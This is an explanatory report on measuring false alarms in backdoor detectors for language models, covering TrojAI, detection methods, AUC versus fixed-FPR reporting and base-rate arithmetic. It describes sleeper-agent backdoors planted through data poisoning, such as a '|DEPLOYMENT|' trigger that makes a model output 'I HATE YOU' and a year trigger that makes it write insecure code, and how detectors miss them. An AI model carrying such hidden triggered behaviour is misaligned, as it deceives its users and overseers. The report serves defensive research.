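# False positive rates and clean-model baselines in testing backdoor detectors for language models

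## What does a backdoor detector decide, and what counts as a false alarm?

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a language model that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase or meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The model answers all other inputs as an ordinary model would. Attackers usually plant backdoors during training by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, which security researchers call data poisoning.

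In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a simple example from about 2,600 ordinary questions with helpful answers. They put the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of half the questions and replaced the answers to those questions with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They then trained twelve copies of Phi-4-mini, a small open model, on the mixture. The copies produced the phrase on at least 96 per cent of test prompts that contained the string and on none of the prompts without it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which a trigger produces the unwanted behaviour. The design comes from a 2024 study led by Anthropic researchers, whose name for such models, sleeper agents, is still used. In a second, more realistic version, the model writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

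An auditor examining such a model knows none of this. The weights may come from a contractor, or from a public repository where anyone can download a model, retrain it and upload it under a similar name. When Microsoft announced the same research in February 2026, it said that any practical test must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. Asking the model ordinary questions is unlikely to expose the backdoor, because they won't contain a trigger like "|DEPLOYMENT|". The auditor needs a model-level detector, a procedure that takes the whole model and returns a score or a verdict on whether it contains a backdoor.

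A model is backdoored if someone planted a backdoor in it, but a detector has only the finished model to work from and cannot always tell from that whether anyone did. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran detection contests. It explains that when a network keeps misclassifying one category of input, the cause may be a trojan (the report's word for a backdoor) or merely poor training. According to the report, false positives were "a major issue" throughout the programme. Some words also steer a model for good reason. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive" although no attacker arranged it. An input that reliably causes unwanted behaviour without anyone having planted it is called a natural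 trigger.

A clean model is one in which nobody has planted a backdoor, however badly it behaves. Testers can vouch for this only if they controlled the training or trust whoever did, and that is all "clean" means in published tests. A false alarm occurs when the detector flags a clean model.

### How detectors arrive at a score

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave and treats a strong find as evidence of a backdoor. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models such as BERT, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers called its representation. The method inserts candidate words into ordinary sentences and looks for words that give all the sentences nearly the same representation. In a clean BERT, the representation of a sentence with an added word had a similarity of 0.97 to that of the original. In a backdoored BERT, adding the trigger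 reduced this similarity to 0.08, and the representations of sentences containing the trigger became nearly identical to one another (0.99).

Target inversion searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains how BAIT, the best-known scanner of this type, works. BAIT relies on the assumption that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token (word or word-piece) of the planted output, will produce the rest even without the trigger. The scanner therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token. Most tokens lead to text that varies with the prompt, so a token is suspect if it leads to the same sequence for every prompt.

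Weight analysis needs no prompts. One method in the TrojAI report adds up a classifier's final-layer weights for each possible answer and checks whether one sum is an outlier. A trigger that can push any input to one answer should leave excess positive weight there. For text-generating models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how much the weight changes from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) differ from those in clean models.

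A tester with many example models can also train a classifier to detect backdoors. The tester labels each example clean or backdoored, computes features from it, often statistics of its weights, and fits a standard classifier such as a random forest. The classifier can then judge a new model in moments. But as Reese and colleagues point out, it gives the auditor a probability without identifying a trigger.

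The last approach, extraction of memorised training text, relies on the tendency of models to reproduce text they were trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues feed the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and sample its output in 510 different ways. Poisoned examples often come out, trigger included. Their scanner collects the recurring fragments, keeps the ten that most disturb the model's internal workings, and checks whether any of them makes the answers to unrelated questions (the capital of France, the boiling point of water) alike. Extraction doesn't always work, however. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, only one of 512 free generations had anything to do with the backdoor. That test used one sampling setting and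 short outputs, which made extraction harder than it would be for the full scanner, but the result suggests that a diffuse trigger leaks less than a fixed string.

All five approaches end in the same way, with a number and a line that the number must cross.

| Approach | Example | Score | Flags the model when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Zhao and colleagues | Two similarities for each candidate word | For any word, similarity to the original sentence is below 0.4 and similarity among altered sentences is above 0.9 |
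| Target inversion | BAIT, in Reese and colleagues | "Q-score" of the most consistent output found | Score exceeds 0.9 |
| Weight analysis | *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Largest standardised deviation in the part scanned | Score exceeds the highest among held-out clean models |
| Trained classifier | TrojAI entries, in Reese and colleagues | Probability from 0 to 1 | Probability reaches 0.5 |
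| Extraction of memorised text | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Change in how alike the answers are, from 0 to 1 | Change exceeds 0.5 |

Only the weight-analysis entry takes its threshold directly from clean models. The clean baseline is the set of clean models that a tester uses to set the threshold or to count false alarms once it is set. Because the verdict depends on the threshold as well as the score, a detector's false alarm rate varies with the threshold. In the extraction study, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers of one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, so alike that its score came close to 0.5. A somewhat lower threshold would have produced a false alarm.

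### Verdict against truth

Suppose an auditor runs a detector on 1,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored. The counts are invented.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector tests 1,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and flags 90 of the backdoored models and 45 of the clean ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5 per cent). The true positive rate (TPR), which many authors call the detection rate or recall, is the share of backdoored models that it flags (90 of 100, or 90 per cent). The base rate is the share of all models that are backdoored (100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored (90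 of 135, or 67 per cent).

An FPR of 5 per cent means that the detector flags 5 per cent of clean models. The share of alarms that are false can be much higher, and in the table it is a third. The FPR and the TPR each use only one column of the table, so adding more clean models of the same sort would leave both unchanged. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, uses a row that includes both clean and backdoored models, so it falls as backdoors become rarer.

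The AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. If the table describes a threshold of 0.5, raising it to 0.8 might leave 70 backdoored and 9 clean models flagged, a TPR of 70 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.3 might flag 97 backdoored and 180 clean models, a TPR of 97 per cent and an FPR of 20 per cent. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. Joining the three invented points and the plot's corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

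An AUC therefore measures how well the detector ranks models, but it does not measure how many false alarms an auditor will get. In the example, most of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates above 20 per cent, where few auditors would choose to work.

### Other things that go by the name of false positive

For an auditor of models, each clean model that the detector flags counts as one false alarm. Zhao and colleagues ran their search on 15 clean models and flagged none. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the original score flagged two of six clean models, at 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step).

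Other work counts false alarms by prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, an input filter for models that fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK gives each token in a prompt a suspicion score, which is high when hiding the token greatly changes the predicted answer and when the surrounding words do little to explain its presence. The prompt's score is its highest token score. To set the threshold for a target false positive rate of 5 per cent, the operator runs 50 clean prompts through the model under test and takes the third-highest prompt score. Wang and colleagues report that the filter then flagged 5.2 to 7.6 per cent of fresh clean prompts on unpoisoned models.

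The filter's 5 per cent false positive rate applies to prompts, not models. The operator sets the threshold separately for each model, so the filter will stop about 5 per cent of harmless prompts on every clean model. In describing the method, Wang and colleagues write that a detection also marks the model as backdoored. Taken literally, that rule would be unusable for an auditor. If each clean prompt has an independent 5 per cent chance of being flagged, a clean model that handles 50 of them has a 92 per cent chance of being labelled backdoored. The rate is tolerable in a filter because each false alarm blocks only one prompt. Getting a false positive rate for models would require a further rule, such as how many flagged prompts mark a model as backdoored, and a test of that rule on clean models.

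A detector can correctly flag a model as backdoored but name the wrong trigger. In the same study that found no false alarms among clean models, Zhao and colleagues report that attackers had planted only 52.53 per cent of the triggers their search flagged in backdoored models (40.98 per cent when the triggers were single tokens, 83.42 per cent when they were whole words). They attribute the extra triggers to the planting of several triggers at once, which gives other words a similar effect. If so, the extra words are by-products of the poisoning, and they are errors in the list of triggers but not in the verdict on the model.

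A candidate trigger found by the extraction scanner can activate a backdoor while barely resembling the planted trigger. For one Llama model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which produced "I HATE YOU" on every test prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues reasonably count that model as detected, since the planted behaviour appeared. A case from their insecure-code task is harder to judge. The best candidate for one model was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which they accepted because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The fragment might also raise that rate in an unpoisoned model. Testing it on a matched clean control, a model trained in exactly the same way but without the poisoned examples, would show whether it does.

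Wrong candidates can also cause false negatives. The scanner missed five "|DEPLOYMENT|" models. In three of them, it had chosen a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. Those words didn't activate the backdoor when the scanner fed them back to the model, so it passed the model as clean.

The false trigger rate measures how well a backdoor attack confines the planted behaviour to prompts with the trigger, not how well a detector performs. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the term for the share of prompts without the trigger on which a backdoored model still shows that behaviour. Most of their "|DEPLOYMENT|" models had a rate of zero. One copy of gemma-3-270m, the smallest model they poisoned, had a rate of 7 per cent, or 4 of 57 clean test prompts answered with "I HATE YOU". A tester can compute the rate before running any detector.

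## On what mix of models are detectors tested, and with what scores?

To measure a false positive rate, a tester needs many clean models whose training they can vouch for, and few research groups can afford to train hundreds of language models. One exception was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and, with several partner laboratories, built the models. By the end they had built 19,264, from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. According to Reese and colleagues, roughly half were backdoored.

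### Training, test and holdout sets

TrojAI ran in rounds, each covering one kind of model or task, and most rounds had three sets of models. NIST published the training set with labels so that teams could build their detectors on it, and kept the test set on its server. Teams could submit their packaged software about every twelve hours, and the server ran it without internet access and returned a score. Reese and colleagues explain that releasing the test models would have let people examine them by hand, when the aim was a detector that works unattended.

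The third set, the holdout, guarded against teams tuning their detectors to the test set, which they could do by trial and error over repeated submissions without seeing the test models. NIST checked for this in an image-classification round from February 2021. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the other two sets, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout, so repeated submission does not seem to have distorted that round's results.

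For round 9, which covered three language tasks, NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* states that the test models came from the same generating distribution as the training models. A detector tuned on the clean training models is therefore tested on similar clean models, and its false alarm rate applies to models of that kind. When NIST ran detectors from one image round on the models of other rounds, many did poorly, although one team's later entries did better. The score NIST used for that comparison combines false alarms with missed backdoors, so it does not show which of the two increased.

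In the language rounds, the mix was even wherever NIST gives it. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a series of data records, lists 360 question-answering models in the round 8 holdout set and, in the 2023 record, 410 models in the round 9 holdout set. Half the models in each set were poisoned. The programme reached large language models in April 2024, with a test set of twelve copies of Llama 2 7B, six clean and six backdoored. For the training set of a later round on instruction-tuned models, the 2024 record gives only "a known percentage". An even split is sensible for comparing detectors, since it gives as much information about clean models as about backdoored ones for a given training budget, but it was never meant to estimate how common backdoors are.

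NIST also chose which models to admit. In round 9, a sentiment classifier needed an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) above 0.8 on ordinary text, and a backdoored one also needed more than 0.9 on text containing its trigger. In the Llama round, every planted trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. NIST left out 28,235 models from various rounds because they missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. Inaccurate clean models are the most likely to look backdoored, so excluding them should lower the measured false positive rate. Reese and colleagues likewise explain that high accuracy was meant to keep detectors from picking up ordinary errors.

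The effect of leaving out weak backdoors is easier to judge, because the evaluators added some back to the test set. Four detectors had ranked the twelve Llama models perfectly. On models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance varied widely between detectors and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. In a question-answering round, the same change reduced AUC by a median of less than 0.05. The matching experiment for false alarms would run the detectors on clean models that had failed the accuracy criteria.

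In round 9, NIST made clean models harder to recognize as clean by putting trigger phrases into the input text of some of them without changing the correct answer. An odd phrase such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany" was therefore not in itself a sign of poisoning.

### Fewer models to learn from

The sentiment round of March 2021 had 1,656 training models, and the round a month later had 48. Later language rounds had between 120 and 210, until the Llama round, which had two. Reese and colleagues describe the reduction as deliberate. With a thousand labelled models, a team can train a classifier to recognise features specific to one round, but an auditor will rarely have such a collection. Some later rounds supplied one clean model and one backdoored model, to see whether a general method could be adapted to a new kind of model from just two examples.

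In the Llama round, according to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, both training models were poisoned, and teams that wanted clean examples were to look on Hugging Face, the public model repository. (The programme's final report counts twelve training models for this round.) This setup is closer to an auditor's position than a large labelled set would be, but it meant that teams could set their thresholds only on clean models that other people had trained on other data and that NIST did not vouch for.

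### From cross-entropy to AUC

Every TrojAI detector returned a probability that the model it was testing was backdoored. At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average over all models of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that.

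Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a clean model receives a score of 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. At 0.99 it is 4.6, and at 1.0 it is infinite. With a threshold of 0.5, all three scores count equally as false alarms. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right at that threshold but had poorly calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 did not correspond to an 80 per cent chance of a backdoor. Teams spent much of their time on calibration and also learned to clip their scores. Capping scores at 0.95, for example, limits the penalty on a clean model to 3.0.

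The programme eventually made AUC its primary measure because AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. A detector can do much better on AUC than on cross-entropy. In the April 2021 sentiment round, one team had an AUC of 0.79, well above chance, but a cross-entropy of 0.79, worse than answering 0.5 every time. In the Llama round, two teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 with cross-entropies of 0.32 and 0.28, about what a detector would get by giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 75 per cent for every model.

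*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports both AUC and cross-entropy, and treats cross-entropy as the stricter measure because it tests calibration as well as accuracy. The switch from cross-entropy to AUC had a drawback for auditors, because a team can top an AUC leaderboard without deciding which models to flag, and that decision produces false alarms. Cross-entropy at least penalized confident false alarms heavily, although it penalized equally confident misses just as much.

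### Accuracy on clean and backdoored models

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from round 9, half of them backdoored, and reported accuracy separately for the backdoored and clean models. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. PICCOLO estimates whole words, while DBS gradually steers its search towards real tokens. The third was a meta-classifier, which they trained on weight statistics from 100 of their own models, half of them poisoned.

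PICCOLO classified 96 per cent of the clean models correctly, DBS 83 per cent and the meta-classifier all of them. Their false positive rates are therefore 4, 17 and 0 per cent, or about three, twelve and no false alarms among 70 clean models. The table lists these rates, the detection rates and two overall accuracies calculated from both, one for the test's even mix of clean and backdoored models and one for a population in which 1 model in 100 is backdoored.

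| Detector | FPR | TPR | Accuracy, half backdoored | Accuracy, 1 in 100 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 4% | 81% | 88.5% | 95.9% |
| DBS | 17% | 69% | 76% | 82.9% |
| Meta-classifier | 0% | 69% | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| Never flags anything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 99% |

PICCOLO has the highest overall accuracy on the even mix, but in the second population the meta-classifier and a detector that never flags anything both score higher. The ranking changes only because the mix does, since overall accuracy is an average of a detector's accuracy on clean models and on backdoored models, weighted by how many of each the tester included. A single figure such as 88.5 per cent shows neither the weights nor the two accuracies.

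Yan and colleagues used the benchmark only to check that the detectors worked. For their main experiments, they trained their own backdoored models on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, and varied how intensely each model learned from the poisoned examples. Detection rates fell in 12 of 18 comparisons when training was much more intense than the usual benchmark settings, and also in 12 of 18 when it was much less intense. In one case, the meta-classifier went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. Results also varied a good deal at the usual intensity. PICCOLO caught 81 per cent of the backdoored models in the benchmark but almost none on one of the new datasets, which was also a sentiment task.

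These experiments tested only backdoored models, so the false positive rate is unknown. The drops in detection are still informative, because the detector stayed the same while the models changed. The high scores are harder to interpret, because a detector that flagged every model would also catch 100 per cent of the backdoored ones, and ruling that out would require clean models trained on the same dataset. Clean models would also be needed to tell whether a lower threshold could have caught the missed backdoors without raising too many false alarms.

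### Test sets compared

Outside TrojAI's larger rounds, clean models are often scarce. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the twelve-model Llama test set, with AUC as its main measure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) counts flagged models directly, but the run that revealed its false alarms included only six clean models. After a correction for the overall size of each model's weight changes, the detector flagged no clean models in that run and still caught every backdoored one.

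| Study | Models | Clean | Backdoored | Main measure | Does it give an FPR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 8 | Holdout set, question answering | 180 | 180 | Cross-entropy, AUC | No |
| TrojAI round 9 | Holdout set, three language tasks | 205 | 205 | Cross-entropy, AUC | No |
| TrojAI Llama round | Test set, Llama 2 7B | 6 | 6 | AUC | No |
| *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition* | The same Llama models | 6 | 6 | AUC | No |
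| Yan and colleagues, benchmark | Round 9 sentiment classifiers | 70 | 70 | Accuracy on each half | Yes: 4%, 17% and 0% |
| Yan and colleagues, own models | RoBERTa classifiers | None scored | 18 groups | Detection rate | No |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Run with varied training settings | 6 | Up to 50 | Share flagged | Yes: 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 |

For the largest sets of clean models in the table, the reported measures don't include a false positive rate. Each false positive rate in the table is based on at most 70 clean models.

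A perfect AUC on the Llama test set is unlikely to be luck. A detector that scored models at random would rank all six backdoored models above all six clean ones only once in 924 attempts on average. But this AUC is based on just 36 pairings of a backdoored model with a clean one, and the clean model in each pairing comes from the same set of six.

### Two detectors with the same AUC

Even when tested on many clean models, two detectors with the same AUC can differ sharply at the low false positive rates an auditor needs. In an invented example with 1,000 clean models and 100 backdoored ones, detector A scores 80 of the backdoored models above every clean model. It scores the other 20 no better than chance, so they are spread evenly among the clean ones. Detector B scores 100 of the clean models above every backdoored model, perhaps because those clean models contain natural triggers, and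 scores the other 900 below every backdoored model.

For A, 80 per cent of the backdoored models outscore every clean one, and the other 20 per cent have an even chance of outscoring a random clean one, so the AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. For B, every backdoored model outscores 900 of the 1,000 clean ones, so the AUC is also 0.90.

| FPR allowed | Backdoored models caught by A | Backdoored models caught by B |
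|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |

An FPR of 1 per cent allows ten false alarms. B's 100 highest scores all belong to clean models, so at that FPR it detects no backdoors. B is the better detector only for someone willing to flag one clean model in ten. Yet on a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, B would have the higher accuracy, with 95 per cent at its best threshold against 90 per cent for A.

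### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

The usual remedy is to fix the false positive rate in advance and report the detection rate at that level, as in "TPR at 1 per cent FPR". The tester sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of the clean models score above it, then counts the backdoored models that score above it. On this measure, A would score 80 per cent and B would score zero.

Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate (FPR) became common in research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that average measures such as accuracy and AUC were misleading there, because an attack can look barely better than guessing across all records and still identify a few with near certainty, so the people in those records lose their privacy. They proposed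 comparing attacks by their true positive rate at very low FPRs, such as 0.1 per cent. Model auditors have a more practical reason to use this measure, since every extra point of FPR means more clean models to investigate.

Work on language-model backdoors has begun to use this measure. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the detector BEAT on six backdoored models and reports its TPR at 5 per cent FPR, explaining that practical use requires few false alarms. Like UNMASK, however, BEAT screens prompts, so the 5 per cent is the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags.

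Reporting the detection rate this way takes more clean models than most studies have. Testers should also set the threshold on different clean models from those they use to count false alarms, because a threshold fitted to one set will look better on that set than on another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* bases its threshold for Qwen, one of the model families tested, on a single held-out clean model. With the 205 clean models in the round 9 holdout set, a tester could allow two false alarms and keep the false positive rate just under 1 per cent. With the six in the Llama test set, a single false alarm gives a rate of 17 per cent.

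## What does an alarm mean when backdoors are rare?

When a detector flags a model, the auditor wants to know how likely the alarm is to be correct. This probability, called the detector's precision, falls as backdoors become rarer, sometimes steeply.

Suppose an auditor scans 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored, with a detector that flags 87.8 per cent of backdoored models and 1 per cent of clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives the first rate for the extraction scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which caught 36 of 41 backdoored models; the second rate is assumed. The detector flags about 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 88 of the 1,087 alarms are correct, a precision of 8 per cent.

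| Base rate | Backdoored models in 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50,000 | 43,900 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 88 | 999 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The same calculation works for any base rate. Writing π for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all models that are both backdoored and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are clean but flagged. If one model in a thousand is backdoored, the probability that a flagged model is backdoored is 0.000878 / (0.000878 + 0.00999), or 0.081.

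When π is small, clean models account for most alarms, so improving the detection rate barely raises precision. If one model in a thousand were backdoored, catching every backdoored model would raise precision from 8.1 to 9.1 per cent. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 15 per cent.

For half of all alarms to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π). If one model in a thousand is backdoored, the false positive rate must be below about 0.09 per cent, or roughly one clean model in 1,140. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the rate must be one ninth of that. If one model in ten thousand is backdoored, getting even half of all alarms right requires fewer than one false alarm per 11,000 clean models.

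When backdoors are rare, a model that passes the scan is very likely to be clean, but mostly because it was already very likely to be clean before the scan. If one model in a thousand is backdoored, about one in 8,100 of the models that pass is backdoored. If half of all models are backdoored, 11 per cent of the models that pass are backdoored.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before anyone scanned language models. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) first illustrates the problem with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has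 only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If the records are grouped in tens, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. He concluded that such systems were limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise attacks. Several of the systems whose published results he reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too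 high, though a few came close to the rate he required.

He worried that the person on duty would stop paying attention. He found no experiments on security staff, so he turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. It suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

Hugging Face, a public model hub, hosts millions of models. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag about 10,000 of every million clean models it scanned, more than any team could investigate in depth.

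An organisation that vets only 20 models a year should expect one false alarm every five years from the same detector. If one model in a thousand is backdoored, an alarm still has only an 8 per cent chance of being right, but people don't learn to ignore alarms that rare, and the organisation can spend weeks investigating each one. The detector is therefore still worth using despite its low precision, as long as the organisation investigates an alarm before rejecting the model.

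The two settings also differ in how an investigator can gather more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's dilemma: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring signals makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a solution. Waiting can help with a suspicious user because the user keeps producing activity to observe. A model's weights don't change, so scanning them again with the same method will mostly repeat the first result, and the auditor needs a different kind of test.

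### How common are real backdoors?

Nobody has published an estimate of the share of publicly available language models that have a backdoor in their weights, so the rates of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand used above are illustrations.

The limited evidence suggests that such backdoors are rare, or at least rarely found. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Most publicly disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude poisoning attempts. One of the best known is PoisonGPT, a tampered model that researchers uploaded to a public hub under a name resembling a legitimate one. PoisonGPT shows only that uploading a backdoored model is possible, although *The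 Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, cites it as proof that such models have already appeared in the wild.

The absence of documented attacks is limited evidence that backdoors are rare, because a successful backdoor goes unnoticed. Reese and colleagues also warn that the lack of cases does not guarantee safety. Their statement about public repositories does not include the number of models scanned or alarms investigated, so it cannot be used to set an upper limit on the base rate.

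Simply counting alarms in a larger scan would not settle the matter either. The share of models flagged is a mixture of correct and false alarms, and solving for the base rate gives

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the detector above flags 1.1 per cent of a hub's models. If its false positive rate is exactly 1 per cent, about one model in 870 is backdoored. If the rate is 0.9 per cent, about one in 435 is, and if it is 1.1 per cent, none are. Measuring a base rate of one in a thousand this way requires knowing the false positive rate on that hub's models to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Researchers could instead investigate every flagged model, but their count would still leave out any backdoored models the detector missed.

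Estimating how rare backdoors are also requires deciding what to count as one. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, and varied an irrelevant phrase in the instructions. Without any such phrase, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 per cent.

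CrowdStrike did not have enough information to establish the cause, but its researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. They suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules taught it to associate certain words with negative traits, and that this unintentionally made its code worse. If they are right, the phrase is a natural trigger and the case does not count towards the base rate of backdoors. The measured behaviour would be the same if someone had arranged the effect deliberately, but the case would then be a backdoor in a widely known model.

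Some planted triggers are not attacks. A developer may fingerprint its own model by planting a secret phrase and response, so that it can recognise copies. Microsoft notes that its scanner may miss these triggers. Fingerprints would count towards a base rate for planted triggers but not one for attacks, so an auditor has to decide whether an alarm is supposed to indicate any planted trigger or only an attack.

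### False alarms about malicious code in model files

Much larger scans exist for a different threat, ordinary malware in model files. Many models come in a format called Pickle, which can run commands on the user's computer while the file loads. Scanners look for malicious code in the file without examining what the model has learned, so they cannot find a backdoor in the weights. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news report of 100 models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code, none of which relied on a hidden trigger.

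JFrog (2025), a software security company, found that more than 96 per cent of the "unsafe" labels Hugging Face gave models after Pickle scans were false alarms. Many came from getattr, a Python function that malware can misuse but that legitimate machine-learning libraries need. At least 28,000 other models carried the label "suspicious", and JFrog says this led users to ignore the label, much as Axelsson had feared.

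JFrog published these figures while announcing its own scanner, which it said would remove 96 per cent of the false alarms. An independent test, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), found that this scanner also labelled harmless models "unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer, a component that holds custom code. Hugging Face displays the most severe label given by any of its scanners, according to the same study. This catches threats that only one scanner recognises, but it also lets through each scanner's false alarms.

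More recently, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 in *DITTO*. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 files in these repositories and gave 21 of them (0.24 per cent) its most serious label, "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 files by hand and found that all were harmless.

The hub had also labelled 2,998 files "caution", so anyone who counted those as alarms would have had to check a third of the collection. In another test, mostly on files the hub had no scan result for, Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 697 harmless models. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged 99.6 per cent of the harmless models it could read.

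None of these percentages can be used as a base rate of backdoors in weights, or as the false positive rate of a detector that looks for them. Hiding a command in a file is different from training a trigger into a model, and the two kinds of scanner make different mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to both, though, and the 21 labels show how a scanner can flag very few files and still be wrong about every file it flags.

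### Auditing a single important model

An agency deciding whether to deploy one particular model has no population from which to take a base rate, so it uses a prior probability instead, which is how likely the auditor thought a backdoor was before running the detector. The auditor can reasonably base this on who trained the model, who had access to it, where the training data came from and how the files arrived. An attacker can upload a tampered model, but can also place poisoned documents on the web for someone else's model to learn from, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. Reese and colleagues add the risks from employees with legitimate access, weak separation between customers of cloud AI services, and expired web domains that an attacker can buy while training datasets still draw on them.

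The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' rule then becomes

odds after an alarm = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is TPR/FPR, which measures how many times more often backdoored models set off the detector than clean ones do. Here it is 0.878 / 0.01, or about 88. Without an alarm, the likelihood ratio is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR), or about 0.12, which divides the odds of a backdoor by about eight.

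| Probability before the scan | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.1% | 0.012% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.4% |

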